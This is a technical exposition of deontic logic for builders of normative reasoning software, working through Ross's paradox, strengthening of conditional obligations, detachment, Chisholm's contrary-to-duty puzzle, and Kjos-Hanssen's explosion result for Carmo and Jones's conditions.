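1. O(V1 and N1) and O(V2 and N2). These are the two norms.
2. O(N1) and O(N2), from line 1 by inheritance.
3. O(N1 and N2), from line 2 by aggregation.

You would have to tell both couples that you are coming, although you can visit only one. Restricting aggregation to duties that are jointly possible doesn't prevent this, because you can make both phone calls. Horty concluded that a system should combine whole norms rather than their separate consequences.

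Meheus and colleagues, whose own logic derives line 3, reply that the translation is wrong. In Horty's description, you should notify your parents and then visit them, but the logical "and" does not express order. More seriously, the formula also omits the fact that you have to notify people only because you are going to visit them. Meheus and colleagues suggest stating the duty to visit separately and making the duty to notify depend on it.

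In the notation used here, that gives O(V1) with O(N1|V1), and O(V2) with O(N2|V2). The result now depends on how the system derives an unconditional duty from a conditional one. With factual detachment, the duty to notify arises only when the condition is true, so you have to notify only the couple you are actually going to visit. V1 should then mean "you are going to visit your parents", since a duty to notify them that began with the visit would come too late.

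Another rule, deontic detachment, requires only a duty to bring the condition about. From O(V1) and O(N1|V1) we can infer O(N1), and O(N2) follows in the same way. Aggregation then again yields the duty to notify both couples.

The conditional notation can have another unwanted result, because O(V1) now holds unconditionally. If the phones are down, you still ought to turn up unannounced. That may be right for a family visit, but it would be wrong for an inspector whom the law allows to enter a factory only after giving notice.

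Meheus and colleagues contrast the parents with a case in which splitting is correct. You ought to attend your daughter's wedding and buy her a gift, and you ought to attend your son's wedding and buy him a gift. The weddings are on the same day in different parts of the country, so you can attend only one, but you can and should buy both gifts. The same four treatments give the following results for the two cases.

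| Treatment of the norms | Parents | Weddings |
|---|---|---|
| One duty with "and", which the system may split | notify both couples: wrong | buy both gifts: right |
| One duty with "and", which the system never splits | notify only as part of a visit: right | buy a gift only as part of attending: wrong |
| Second act conditional on the first, with factual detachment only | notify only the couple you will visit: right | buy a gift only for the wedding you will attend: wrong |
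| Second act conditional on the first, with deontic detachment | notify both couples: wrong | buy both gifts: right |

Each treatment gets one case right and the other wrong. The English sentences have the same structure, so a translator has to know why the norm joins the two acts.

### Why a simple restriction on splitting fails

Sven Danielsson proposed in 2005 inferring O(A) from O(A and B) only when A and B are independent, meaning that B could be true or false while A is false. A duty to close the door and turn on the light would still split into two duties. Ross's inference seems to fail, because it depends on rewriting "post" as "(post or burn) and post" and then dropping the second part. These parts are not independent, since if the letter is neither posted nor burned, it can't have been posted.

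Hansen shows that the paradox returns as soon as there is an unrelated duty, such as one to write the letter in the first place:

1. O(post) and O(write). These are the two duties.
2. O(post and write), from line 1 by aggregation.
3. O((post or burn) and ((post or not burn) and write)), from line 2 by replacement of equivalents.
4. O(post or burn), from line 3 by the restricted rule.

Line 4 satisfies Danielsson's condition because someone who neither posts nor burns the letter may or may not have written it. Hansen also shows that a stricter test of independence doesn't solve the problem. The piano case also remains a problem, because closing the window and playing the piano are independent acts.

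The restriction also blocks useful inferences. For example, a traveller who may bring a carton of cigarettes and three quarts of liquor into the United States could no longer conclude that they may bring the liquor. Hansen suggests that agreeing on what the operators mean might reduce the need to change the axioms.

### Exact semantics

Line 3 adds burning to a duty that didn't involve it. Classical logic allows this because the old and new sentences are true in exactly the same situations. Truthmaker semantics, which the philosopher Kit Fine applied to commands and duties in 2018, instead analyzes a sentence by what makes it true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the truthmaker for "it rains" is a state of its raining and nothing more. A state of rain and sunshine is not an exact truthmaker, because the sunshine is irrelevant.

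For commands, actions take the place of states. Elgin, in *Compliance and Conjunction*, sets out Fine's rules for when an act complies exactly with a command:

- An act complies with "A and B" if it consists of one act that complies with A and another that complies with B.
- An act complies with "A or B" if it complies with A or complies with B.
- An act complies with "not A" if it contravenes A.

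One command then entails another if every act that complies with the first contains an act that complies with the second, and every act that complies with the second is part of some act that complies with the first.

Ross's inference fails the second condition because burning the letter complies with "post or burn" but is not part of any act of posting. The unwanted inference from a conflict also fails, because an impossible combination of erasing and not erasing would contain no act of painting the lobby.

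"Anaesthetise and cut" still entails "cut", because cutting is part of the combined act, so the semantics keeps the Jones inference but does not solve the surgeon's problem. Under the rules as Elgin states them, "fight or serve, and do not fight" does not entail "serve", because one formally compliant act combines fighting with not fighting and contains no service. To handle Smith's case, the builder would have to exclude combinations that nobody can perform.

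"Do not steal" also does not entail "do not steal while being a reader of Proust". One can comply with the second command by not reading Proust, which is no part of refraining from stealing. A program does not need this inference if it tests proposed acts directly, because a theft by a reader of Proust contains a theft and so violates the general prohibition.

One version for permission and obligation says that P(A) is true if every act that exactly realises A is admissible, and O(A) is true if at least one required act exactly realises A. Free choice is then valid, because the acts that realise "cake or fruit" are those that realise "cake" plus those that realise "fruit". The permission explosion does not follow, because P(keep) no longer implies P(keep or sell), since selling may be inadmissible, and "keep" is no longer interchangeable with "keep and sell, or keep and not sell".

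These clauses also solve the surgeon's problem. The required act is the whole operation, which exactly realises "anaesthetise and cut" but not "cut". By the same reasoning, though, Jones's duty to tell a joke no longer follows from his duty to joke and sing. Aggregation also fails, because two acts may each be listed as required when their combination is not.

The treatment of "or" in duties is worse. Posting the letter exactly realises "post or burn", so Ross's inference is valid again, although it no longer suggests that burning is permitted. If O(A or B) is true, some required act also realises A or realises B, so O(A) or O(B) must be true. A law that tells a firm to erase or anonymise a record would then require one of the two in particular, which most legislators who offer a choice don't intend.

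Elgin also objects to the requirement of exactness itself. Suppose Jill tells Jack to fill one beaker with red liquid and another with blue. Jack presses a button that fills the first beaker with red and half-fills the second with blue, then tops up the second from a jug. Jack has obeyed, but neither act complies exactly with either half of the command, because the first does more than fill the red beaker and the second only partly fills the blue one. The same problem arises in software whenever a single operation erases a record and writes part of a required log entry.

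This approach needs additions to handle conditional duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can also avoid a conditional duty by making its condition false, and Fine (2024), in *Compliance and Command III*, looks for something analogous to actions that could comply with a conditional command. Classical provers also routinely rewrite formulas into logically equivalent ones before searching for a proof, which in this approach could change what a norm requires. Someone building such a system would have to represent acts and their parts explicitly.

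The approach still helps with diagnosis because it shows which inferences depend on adding unrelated content to a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions work by Anglberger and Korbmacher that relates the approach to one of Goble's logics for conflicting duties. But none of these versions handles every case correctly, so the builder needs to draft norms carefully whichever semantics they choose.

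### Drafting rules

- If a permission offers a choice, write a separate permission for each alternative. "The firm may keep or anonymise the record" becomes P(keep) and P(anonymise), with a further prohibition if the firm may not do both. The formula "P(keep) or P(anonymise)" is for a drafter who doesn't know which of the two is allowed.
- If a duty offers a choice, keep it as one duty, O(erase or anonymise), and record separately that the norm accepts either alternative. Use a special operator for permissions that a norm grants. Otherwise, a contract that forbids anonymising will produce a contradiction.
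- An "or" in the condition of a duty, as in "anyone who collects or buys data must register", raises different problems and should not be translated by these rules.
- For every "and" in a duty, ask whether each act should still be done if the other becomes impossible. If so, as with the wedding gifts, write two duties.
- If the second act matters only because of the first, make it conditional, and check what happens when the first act is obligatory but will not take place. If the second act is harmful without the first, add a duty to refrain from it in that context.
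- If neither act has any point without the other, use a single symbol for the whole package, such as "operate under anaesthetic". No rule can then split it. The program will be unable to answer questions about the parts unless the drafter adds those answers.
- Label the duties that come directly from a norm, and keep the label separate from anything the program derives. Giordani, in *Reason-based Deontic Logic*, builds a similar distinction into the logic by separating basic reasons from derivative ones. A planner should take its tasks only from the labelled duties and check each complete plan against all of them.

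## Deciding when a conditional obligation carries over to new circumstances

A conditional norm specifies one circumstance, but every real case has others. A firm may have a duty to erase any record it has processed unlawfully, but a particular record may also be ten years old, or the customer may have died. The system needs rules for deciding whether the duty still applies, and a rule that carries duties over too readily can create a conflict that the norms did not contain.

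John Horty's example about table manners has three norms:

- Do not eat with your fingers: O(not fingers).
- Put your napkin on your lap: O(napkin).
- If the host serves asparagus, eat it with your fingers: O(fingers | asparagus).

People easily follow these norms when asparagus arrives, using their fingers and leaving the napkin where it is. A logic should therefore derive O(napkin | asparagus) but not O(not fingers | asparagus). Parent (2026) calls this the strengthening problem in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*. A solution must carry some duties over to more specific circumstances, but not all of them.

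### Strengthening the antecedent

Strengthening the antecedent of a conditional obligation means adding to its condition, as when we infer O(A|B and C) from O(A|B). Parent argues that obligations could not guide action without some rule of this kind, because a condition always occurs alongside other circumstances. A child who has heard only "do not eat with your fingers" will assume that this covers asparagus, and is right to do so until someone mentions that asparagus is an exception.

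The conclusion O(napkin | asparagus) may look odd, since asparagus is no reason to use a napkin. *Deontic modality based on preference* considers a similar worry about a logic in which tying your shoelaces could carry an obligation to save a rainforest, and replies that the logic isn't meant to track what gives rise to an obligation. O(A|B) is best read as "A is required where B holds", whether or not B is the reason A is required.

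Without restrictions, however, the rule turns the table manners into an explosion:

1. O(not fingers). This is the general norm.
2. O(fingers | asparagus). This is the exception.
3. O(not fingers | asparagus), from line 1 by strengthening.
4. O(fingers and not fingers | asparagus), from lines 2 and 3 by aggregation.
5. O(B | asparagus) for any B, from line 4 by inheritance.

Lines 1 and 2 do not conflict because they concern different contexts. Line 3 applies the general norm to the exception, and a guest with asparagus then has a duty to insult the host. Further strengthening spreads the explosion to every more specific context, such as asparagus at a wedding. The result is worse if etiquette only permits eating asparagus with fingers. P(fingers | asparagus) means "not O(not fingers | asparagus)", which contradicts line 3, so any sentence follows.

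Strengthening only when the duty can still be fulfilled under the new condition doesn't solve the problem here, because one can eat asparagus with a fork.

A programmer can also adopt the unrestricted rule without noticing. Straßer (2010), in *An Adaptive Logic Framework for Conditional Obligations and Deontic Dilemmas*, points out that the ordinary "if … then" of logic includes this rule, since "if B, then O(A)" implies "if B and C, then O(A)".

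### Splitting a condition that contains "or"

The norm "anyone who collects or buys data must register" seems to say that anyone who collects data must register. A general rule for this would infer O(A|B) from O(A|B or C). But that rule already contains unrestricted strengthening:

1. O(A|B). This is any conditional obligation.
2. O(A | (B and C) or (B and not-C)), from line 1, because the new condition is equivalent to B.
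3. O(A|B and C), from line 2 by splitting.

In the table manners example, every dinner either includes asparagus or does not. Splitting the dinner condition into these two cases gives O(not fingers | asparagus), and the explosion follows as before.

*Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) discusses a weaker rule, found in some ranking-based logics, under which if "B or C" triggers an obligation, then at least one of B and C triggers it. This rule is safe but doesn't determine which one, so the program still couldn't determine whether a firm that collects data must register. It is better for the drafter to write O(register | collects) and O(register | buys) as two norms, because the drafter knows that the legislator meant both. A general rule would also split conditions that nobody wrote with an "or".

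### Ranking situations from best to worst

Hansson's ranking account, which David Lewis generalised in 1974, gives a principled reason to reject unrestricted strengthening. In this Hansson-Lewis semantics, O(A|B) holds when A is true in all the best situations where B is true. The following ranking makes all three rules of table manners true.

| Rank | Situation |
|---|---|
| Best | no asparagus, no fingers, napkin |
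| Second | asparagus, fingers, napkin |
| Third | asparagus, fingers, no napkin |
| Worst | everything else |

In the best situations overall, the guest does not eat with their fingers, but in the best situations where asparagus is served, they do. An obligation can fail to carry over when a condition is added, because the added condition can exclude all the situations that were best before.

The duty to use a napkin also carries over to asparagus in this ranking, but only because of the order of the second and third rows. If we swap them, all three norms remain true, yet the best situation with asparagus has no napkin. A logic derives only what holds in every ranking that fits the premises, so it can't derive O(napkin | asparagus).

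To recover some strengthening, many systems use a rule called rational monotonicity, which lets us infer O(A|B and C) from O(A|B) and P(C|B). The permission P(C|B) means that C is true in some of the best B-situations. Those are then the best situations in which both B and C hold. A is true in all of them because O(A|B) means that A is true in all the best B-situations. For example, if some of the best dinners are by candlelight, then the duty to use a napkin at dinner also applies at candlelit dinners. *Rational Monotony in I/O Logic* describes the rule as the weak form of strengthening in Åqvist's system G, the strongest of three standard systems.

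The argument assumes that we can compare any two situations. Suppose a bad situation is worse than one good situation but not comparable with the others. If the new condition excludes that one good situation, no remaining situation is better than the bad one, so it counts among the best. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, consider the assumption very strong and inappropriate for their purposes. The assumption is also hard to combine with conflicts between duties. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, developed a version of the semantics that needs no best situation. If all situations are comparable, it yields standard deontic logic. If some may not be, it yields a weaker logic that allows conflicts.

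Rational monotonicity doesn't carry the napkin obligation over to the asparagus case either, because it applies only if asparagus is permitted. In the Hansson-Lewis semantics, the other two norms rule this out. In the best situations overall, nobody uses fingers. If one of them included asparagus, it would also be among the best situations with asparagus, and in those the guest does use fingers. So none of them includes asparagus, and O(not asparagus) follows. Parent, who takes this objection from Horty, calls it the fallacy of the prohibited exception. Being served asparagus becomes a violation merely because a special rule applies to it.

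We could avoid this by ranking "asparagus with fingers" level with the best situation, but then the guest uses fingers in one of the best situations, so O(not fingers) is no longer true. Parent calls this loss of the general norm the drowning effect. A program that checks compliance can't report a violation of a norm that no longer holds.

### Factual detachment

A firm that has processed a record unlawfully wants to know what it must do now. Factual detachment lets a program infer that obligation, O(E), from the conditional obligation O(E|U) and the fact U. Without a rule like this, the program could list conditional duties but could not conclude from them what anyone must actually do.

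Yet the rule creates the asparagus conflict even without strengthening. Once asparagus is served, O(fingers | asparagus) yields O(fingers), while the general norm still gives O(not fingers). Aggregation and inheritance then produce the explosion, this time among unconditional obligations.

How much the rule carries over also depends on when a program counts as having the fact B. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, distinguish two extremes. The cautious version detaches A only if B is exactly what the program knows. A program that also knows the customer's name can derive nothing from a norm that does not mention names. The bold version detaches A whenever the known facts entail B, which amounts to unrestricted strengthening. A program that applies every norm whose condition appears in its database uses the bold version.

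The Hansson-Lewis semantics rejects factual detachment, since a fact about the actual situation does not determine which situations are best. *Dyadic obligations* (2024) considers this an advantage, and treats the failure of factual detachment and of strengthening as the main formal feature of conditional obligations that allow exceptions. Prakken and Sergot disagree, arguing that a duty with exceptions should still lead to an actual duty by default, and that the Hansson-Lewis semantics does not allow this inference. They conclude that its formulas describe what is best within a context, not duties that hold unless something defeats them.

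A weaker rule does hold. O(A) follows from O(A|B) if B is settled, meaning that no situation without B is still open. The best situations overall are then the best B-situations. Suppose someone who breaks a promise ought to apologise. While the person can still keep the promise, the duty to apologise applies only in the context of breaking it. Once it is too late to keep the promise, the duty to apologise becomes unconditional and the duty to keep the promise lapses.

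Prakken and Sergot insist that "settled" must be objective. A homeowner who has decided to put up a forbidden fence hasn't made the fence unavoidable, so the prohibition still applies. A program that uses this rule must therefore record whether each fact is true and whether anyone can still change it.

The passage of time also brings back the strengthening problem. Suppose I ought to attend a neighbour's party this week and pay my taxes next week, and I miss the party. All the situations that were best before are no longer possible. I should still pay my taxes, but the semantics doesn't guarantee that I pay them in the best of the remaining situations.

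### Deontic detachment

Deontic detachment, the step from O(A|B) and O(B) to O(A), is useful for planning. A firm that must appoint a data protection officer, and must publish the officer's contact details if it appoints one, should prepare to do both.

The rule is valid in the Hansson-Lewis semantics. If O(B) holds, B is true in all the best situations overall, so they are also the best B-situations, and A is true in them.

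The difficulty comes when something ought to happen but won't. In Chisholm's puzzle, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't, he ought not to tell them. In fact, he doesn't go.

1. O(go), O(tell | go) and O(not tell | not go). These are the norms.
2. O(tell), from O(go) and O(tell | go) by deontic detachment.
3. O(not tell), from O(not tell | not go) and the fact that he doesn't go, by factual detachment.

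A logic with both kinds of detachment thus derives a conflict from norms that seem consistent. The Hansson-Lewis semantics avoids this conflict by deriving line 2 but not line 3. However, line 2 describes what the man does in the best situation overall, and would be bad advice for someone who is staying at home. If the program passed on O(tell) without its context, the neighbours would wait for help that isn't coming.

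### Chaining conditional obligations

Chaining combines two conditional obligations by inferring O(A|C) from O(A|B) and O(B|C). This inference often seems natural in regulations. For example, if a firm that loses data must notify the regulator, and a firm that notifies the regulator must keep a copy of the notice, then a firm that loses data apparently must keep a copy.

But chaining can also bring back unrestricted strengthening. In the Hansson-Lewis semantics, O(B|B and C) holds whenever B and C are jointly possible, because B is trivially true in the best situations where both hold. Chaining this with O(A|B) gives O(A|B and C). Any logic that accepts these trivial obligations must therefore reject plain chaining to keep the asparagus exception.

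A more careful version infers O(A|C) from O(A|B and C) and O(B|C), so the first obligation must also hold in the narrower context. This inference is valid in the Hansson-Lewis semantics for the same reason as deontic detachment. It doesn't carry the ban on fingers over to asparagus, because the ban would already have to hold for asparagus.

Even the careful version of chaining causes trouble when combined with the repair that strengthens a duty only while it can be fulfilled. Parent and van der Torre show this with Chisholm's puzzle, in which a man ought to go to help his neighbours, ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell them if he does not go. Chaining the first two duties gives O(tell). The man can tell his neighbours that he is coming and then stay at home, so the repair allows O(tell | not go), which conflicts with the third duty, O(not tell | not go).

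Their alternative infers O(A and B|C) from O(A|B and C) and O(B|C), so the conclusion keeps both links. The man then has a duty to go and tell, which can't carry over to the context of not going because he can't fulfil it there. But inheritance would derive O(tell) from this duty and bring the problem back, so the solution only works in a logic without inheritance.

Longer chains can return to their starting point. In an example from David Makinson, if Alice is invited to dinner, Bob should be; if Bob is, Carol should be; and if Carol is, Alice should not be. When Alice is invited, plain chaining yields a duty not to invite her. Makinson first held that Bob and Carol should be invited and that nothing should follow about Alice. In later work with van der Torre, he treated the case as a dilemma with three acceptable outcomes: invite both Bob and Carol, invite only Bob, or invite neither. One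 could also accept the duty not to invite Alice and take it to show that inviting her was already a violation. Parent and van der Torre find no consensus, so this case belongs in the test suite with whichever answer the builder prefers.

### Joining conditions

Joining conditions means reasoning by cases, inferring O(A|B or C) from O(A|B) and O(A|C). For example, an auditor may know that a firm either collected or bought its data, without knowing which. If either act would oblige the firm to register, the auditor should be able to conclude that it must.

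The Hansson-Lewis semantics also supports this. Each of the best situations in which B or C holds is among the best B-situations or the best C-situations, and A is true in all of those.

Parent and van der Torre present a case against it that goes back to Richard Jeffrey:

1. O(disarmed | war) and O(disarmed | no war). We ought to be disarmed either way.
2. O(armed | we have peace exactly if we are armed). This is the norm for a world where weapons deter attack.
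3. O(disarmed), from line 1 by joining.
4. O(disarmed | we have peace exactly if we are armed), from line 3 by strengthening.

Lines 2 and 4 conflict. Requiring that the duty remain possible to fulfill doesn't block line 4, because we can be disarmed in that context, even though war will follow. The first two norms compare being armed with being disarmed while holding war or peace fixed, but in the context of line 4, whether we have war or peace depends on whether we are armed.

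Strengthening causes the problem more than joining does. Suppose the situations, from best to worst, are disarmed peace, armed peace, disarmed war and armed war. Then both norms in line 1 are true, and so is line 3. In the context of deterrence, only armed peace and disarmed war remain, and armed peace is better, so line 2 is true and line 4 is false. Rational monotonicity doesn't apply here, because the best situation, disarmed peace, lies outside that context. A system can therefore keep the joining rule if it controls strengthening carefully enough.

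### Goble's restriction on strengthening

*A Proposal for Dealing with Deontic Dilemmas* (Goble 2004) extends logics of permitted inheritance, which derive weaker duties only from duties known to be free of conflict, to conditional obligations. Under its rule for adding to a condition, weak rational monotonicity, O(A|B and C) follows from O(A|B) and P(A and C|B). The permission must cover the duty and the new circumstance together. For example, if a guest ought to have a napkin on their lap and may eat asparagus with it there, then the guest ought to have the napkin on their lap when eating asparagus.

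Straßer shows that adding a few true and apparently harmless permissions can make these logics fail. Suppose that one may, in general, eat asparagus without fingers. Goble's rule then gives O(not fingers | asparagus). If etiquette requires fingers for asparagus, this obligation conflicts with that requirement. If etiquette only permits them, the obligation contradicts the permission. Goble had already noticed the problem.

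One might reply that the added permission is false if etiquette requires fingers. Straßer's second example doesn't allow this reply:

1. O(not smoke | hospital). Nobody may smoke in a hospital.
2. P(in the smoking room and not smoke | hospital). In a hospital, one may sit in the smoking room without smoking.
3. P(smoke | hospital and in the smoking room). One may smoke in a hospital's smoking room.
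4. O(not smoke | hospital and in the smoking room), from lines 1 and 2 by Goble's rule.

Lines 1 to 3 could all appear on a sign at the entrance, yet line 4 contradicts line 3. Being allowed to refrain from smoking in a room doesn't show that the general ban applies there, but the rule lets us infer the ban from that permission.

Another problem arises even without strengthening. Goble's logics also allow a condition to move inside a duty, so O(fingers | asparagus) gives O(if asparagus, then fingers). Aggregating this with O(not fingers) produces a duty neither to eat with one's fingers nor to have asparagus. If doing neither is permitted, permitted inheritance yields O(not asparagus). This prohibits the exception again and contradicts the plain statement that one may have asparagus.

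Straßer first considers a stricter rule, which also requires that breaking the duty not be permitted in the new circumstance. This blocks the unwanted results in both examples. But the user then has to state by hand, for every circumstance, that no exception applies. Permitted inheritance has the same drawback.

### Straßer's adaptive version

Straßer prefers an adaptive logic, which applies Goble's rule by default and withdraws the result if the premises prove an exception. In the hospital example, the program may provisionally derive line 4. Line 3 then shows that this application of the rule has failed, and the program withdraws line 4 without contradiction. In a variant of the asparagus example, one country strictly forbids eating with fingers and permits eating asparagus without them. The ban then carries over to asparagus in that country, because the premises do not prove an exception.

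The method is harder to apply when two norms conflict and neither has priority. Suppose a host ought to serve coffee if Beth and Mike visit, but ought not to serve it if Anna visits, because she is allergic. All three may visit together, whichever norm the host follows. If they do, Goble's rule carries both duties over, and they conflict. One way of handling exceptions concludes that the host has one duty or the other, without determining which. Straßer rejects this conclusion and chooses a more cautious strategy that withdraws both duties, so the program reaches no conclusion about the coffee. Someone who thinks the allergy obviously matters more would need to give the norm against serving coffee priority.

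The resulting logics avoid the forms of deontic explosion that Straßer tests. His combined systems also agree with Goble's conditional version of standard deontic logic whenever the premises are consistent in that logic. Straßer acknowledges the loss of monotonicity as a drawback.

Agreement with that benchmark has another drawback. The three table manners are consistent in the benchmark logic, which derives O(not asparagus) from them but not O(napkin | asparagus). Straßer's combined systems must therefore do the same when they have only these three norms. They do better once the user adds that one may have asparagus with a napkin, but the adaptive approach was meant to make such statements unnecessary. The hospital example also depends on line 3. If the program were given only that smoking is allowed in smoking rooms, it would still derive that nobody may smoke in the hospital's smoking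 room.

### Separating what is normal from what is ideal

Parent returns to rankings but uses two, one for how good situations are and one for how normal they are. One situation is at least as good as another if the other violates every norm that the first violates. The general ban on eating with fingers doesn't count as violated when the more specific norm about asparagus overrides it. Eating asparagus with fingers is therefore as good as eating something else without using fingers, so no duty to avoid asparagus follows.

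With a single ranking, this tie would make the general ban disappear. Parent prevents this by comparing only the most normal situations in which a duty is fulfilled with the most normal ones in which it isn't. If the builder states that hosts don't normally serve asparagus, the comparison for O(not fingers) covers only ordinary dinners, and the obligation holds.

The duty to use a napkin still applies when asparagus is served, without any added permission. In general, a listed norm applies under any further condition that leaves it possible to fulfil, unless a more specific norm on the list overrides it. The system is nonmonotonic because adding an overriding norm can remove a conclusion.

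The method requires statements about what is normal, which may not always be available. If half of all dinners included asparagus, the statement that hosts don't normally serve it would be false, and without it the general ban could again be lost to the drowning problem. Parent also leaves automating the system in a theorem prover to future work.

In the coffee example, neither norm is more specific than the other, so under Parent's semantics both carry over when Beth, Mike and Anna all visit. The host then has a duty to serve coffee and a duty not to. This doesn't cause an explosion, because the semantics does not combine the two into one impossible duty. Straßer's approach yields neither duty, so a builder who wants the program to report conflicts should prefer Parent's.

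## Obligations that arise after a violation

A duty still applies after it is violated, unlike a duty suspended by an exception. A guest who eats asparagus with their fingers has done nothing wrong, because asparagus is an exception to the rule against eating with one's fingers. A firm that has processed data unlawfully has done wrong, and it then has further legal duties because of the violation. Duties that arise from a violation are called contrary-to-duty obligations, and many ordinary norms are of this kind. *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples of apologising to a friend one has hurt and paying a fine for books not returned on time. These obligations are hard to formalise, and several logics designed for them explode after a single violation, even when no duties conflict.

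### Chisholm's puzzle

Chisholm's puzzle about the man and his neighbours consists of four sentences. They seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. The most literal translation into standard deontic logic loses the consistency:

1. O(go). The man ought to go to help his neighbours.
2. O(if go, then tell). It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If not go, then O(not tell). If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
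4. Not go. He does not go.
5. O(tell), from lines 1 and 2 by aggregation and inheritance.
6. O(not tell), from lines 3 and 4 by ordinary logic.

Line 5 follows by deontic detachment and line 6 by factual detachment. The two lines together contradict the no-conflict axiom, and if we remove that axiom, everything becomes obligatory.

We could translate lines 2 and 3 in the same way, so that only one kind of detachment applies, but this runs into the problems with the ordinary conditional described earlier. In *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016, English version of a 1996 term paper), Kjos-Hanssen points out that one line then becomes redundant. Line 2 rewritten as "If go, then O(tell)" follows from line 4, and line 3 rewritten as "O(if not go, then not tell)" follows from line 1.

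In Prakken and Sergot's version of the puzzle, there ought to be no dog, there ought to be a warning sign if there is a dog, and there is a dog. A logic might derive both O(no dog) and O(sign) without conflict, since an owner can have a sign without a dog. But aggregation would then combine them into a duty to have both no dog and a warning sign, which Prakken and Sergot call the pragmatic oddity.

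### Listing the duties in each context

Carmo and Jones have published a series of systems for such cases since 1997. They want the dog sentences to be consistent and independent. They also want contrary-to-duty norms to have the same logical form as other conditional norms, because otherwise the right formula for a norm would depend on which other duties existed. The logic should also derive what the owner ideally ought to do, what the owner ought to do as things stand, and that the owner has violated a duty, all without producing the pragmatic oddity.

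Their main device is the function ob, mentioned earlier, where ob(X) is the list of propositions that are obligatory in context X. O(A|B) requires A to be in ob(X) for every context X that lies within B and leaves A possible.

The logic derives unconditional duties by applying ob to two contexts. One contains the situations that are still actually open, and gives the actual duties. The other, which may be larger, contains the situations that are potentially possible, and gives the ideal duties. In both cases, something counts as a duty only if it can be violated. A violation occurs when an ideal duty is not fulfilled.

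Suppose we add a third norm to the dog example: if there is a dog and no sign, there ought to be a fence. The owner's actual duty then depends on which facts can no longer be changed.

| What is settled | Actual duty |
|---|---|
| neither the dog nor the sign | have no dog |
| there is a dog | put up a sign |
| there is a dog and no sign | put up a fence |

In the logic, having a dog also violates the ideal duty to have none. The duties to have no dog and to put up a sign belong to different contexts, so the logic doesn't combine them. Similarly, while Chisholm's man can still go, he has a single actual duty to both go and tell. Once it is settled that he won't go, his actual duty is not to tell.

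These answers depend on what counts as settled. Kjos-Hanssen suggests that the last row makes sense if a person's own decision can settle a fact. Then an owner who has resolved to keep the dog has no actual duty to get rid of it, only a violated ideal duty. Prakken and Sergot's objection about the homeowner and the forbidden fence applies here, because people could replace a duty with an easier one by refusing to fulfil it. A program that gives advice should therefore use the stricter reading, in which a person's decision does not settle a fact.

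The system also has no way to handle exceptions. O(A|B) carries over wherever A is still possible, so the general ban on eating with one's fingers still applies to asparagus. Kjos-Hanssen acknowledges that the system covers cases where a person violates a norm, but not cases where the norm doesn't apply. Anyone using it for norms with exceptions has to write the exceptions into the conditions.

Carmo and Jones restrict the function ob with the conditions below, although no version of the system uses exactly this list.

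| Condition | Content |
|---|---|
| 5(a) | Nothing impossible is obligatory. |
| 5(b) | Whether a proposition is obligatory in a context depends only on which situations in that context make it true. |
| 5(c), strong | If two propositions are obligatory in a context, so is their combination. |
| 5(c), weak | The same, but only if both can be true together in that context. |
| 5(d) | If Y is obligatory in context X, then in any wider context it is obligatory that either X does not hold or Y does. |
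| 5(e) | If a proposition is obligatory in a context, it is also obligatory in every narrower context where it is still possible. |
| 5(f) | If a proposition is obligatory in each of two contexts, it is obligatory in the context that joins them. |
| 5(g) | If Y is obligatory in X, and Z is obligatory in Y, then "Y and Z" is obligatory in X, provided that X, Y and Z can hold together. |

Most of these conditions are context-based versions of familiar rules: 5(c) is aggregation, 5(e) is strengthening for duties that can still be fulfilled, 5(f) joins conditions, and 5(g) is a form of chaining. Condition 5(d) reverses the direction of 5(e) by carrying a duty from a narrower context to a broader one. For example, if an owner with a dog ought to put up a sign, then 5(d) implies that, in general, there ought to be either no dog or a sign.

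### From a broken promise to a duty to dance

In *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, Kjos-Hanssen (2017) proved that conditions 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e) together make arbitrary acts obligatory after a violation, though each condition seems reasonable by itself.

Suppose that Maria ought to keep a promise that has nothing to do with dancing. There are four possible situations, because she either keeps or breaks the promise and either dances or does not.

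1. In the context of all four situations, Maria ought to keep the promise. This is the only duty given.
2. She ought to keep it in the context that leaves out "break and dance", from line 1 by 5(e). Keeping the promise is still possible there.
3. In the context of all four situations, she ought to keep the promise or dance, from line 2 by 5(d).
4. In the context of the broken promise, she ought to keep the promise or dance, from line 3 by 5(e). Dancing makes this possible.
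5. In the context of the broken promise, she ought to dance, from line 4 by 5(b). Within that context, "keep the promise or dance" is true exactly when she dances.

If we leave out "break and not dance" in line 2 instead, the same steps show that she ought not to dance. So after breaking one promise, Maria has a duty to dance and a duty not to. The same is true of any other act that is possible whether or not she keeps the promise.

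Line 3 is Ross's paradox again. Carmo and Jones did not include inheritance among their conditions, but 5(d) and 5(e) together let us weaken "keep" to "keep or dance". The usual defence against the paradox is that the original duty remains in force and still rules out the bad alternative. Here the original duty no longer rules out dancing. Once Maria has broken the promise, dancing is the only way left to satisfy "keep or dance", and 5(e) makes it a duty.

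In 2026, Kjos-Hanssen strengthened the result to full conditional explosion by adding 5(a), which removes the requirement that the unrelated act also be compatible with the original duty.

A tester can easily miss this kind of explosion. Benzmüller and Parent asked their provers whether there was a duty to kill the boss. Deriving that duty requires the premise that killing the boss is possible alongside unlawful processing, but none of their four statements mentioned the boss. The provers' failure to derive the duty therefore doesn't show that the replacement logic is safe from conditional explosion. A proper test should state that the violation has occurred and is settled, and that the unrelated act is still possible but not unavoidable.

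### Attempts to repair the conditions

The problems began with condition 5(e). Carmo and Jones adopted 5(a) to 5(d) in their 1997 paper, with the strong form of 5(c), and mentioned that 5(e) might reasonably be added. Kjos-Hanssen, then a student in Oslo, had seen the paper before it was published and refuted the suggestion in the 1996 term paper, which Jones supervised.

The counterexample has only three situations, one of them ideal. For example, a man can help his neighbours, stay at home and phone them, or stay at home without phoning, and he ought to help. The conditions then make "help or phone" obligatory, and also "help or stay at home without phoning". By 5(e), both duties carry over to the context in which he stays at home, where by 5(b) they become a duty to phone and a duty not to phone. The strong form of 5(c) combines these into an impossible duty, which 5(a) rules out. So the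 conditions can't all hold in this case.

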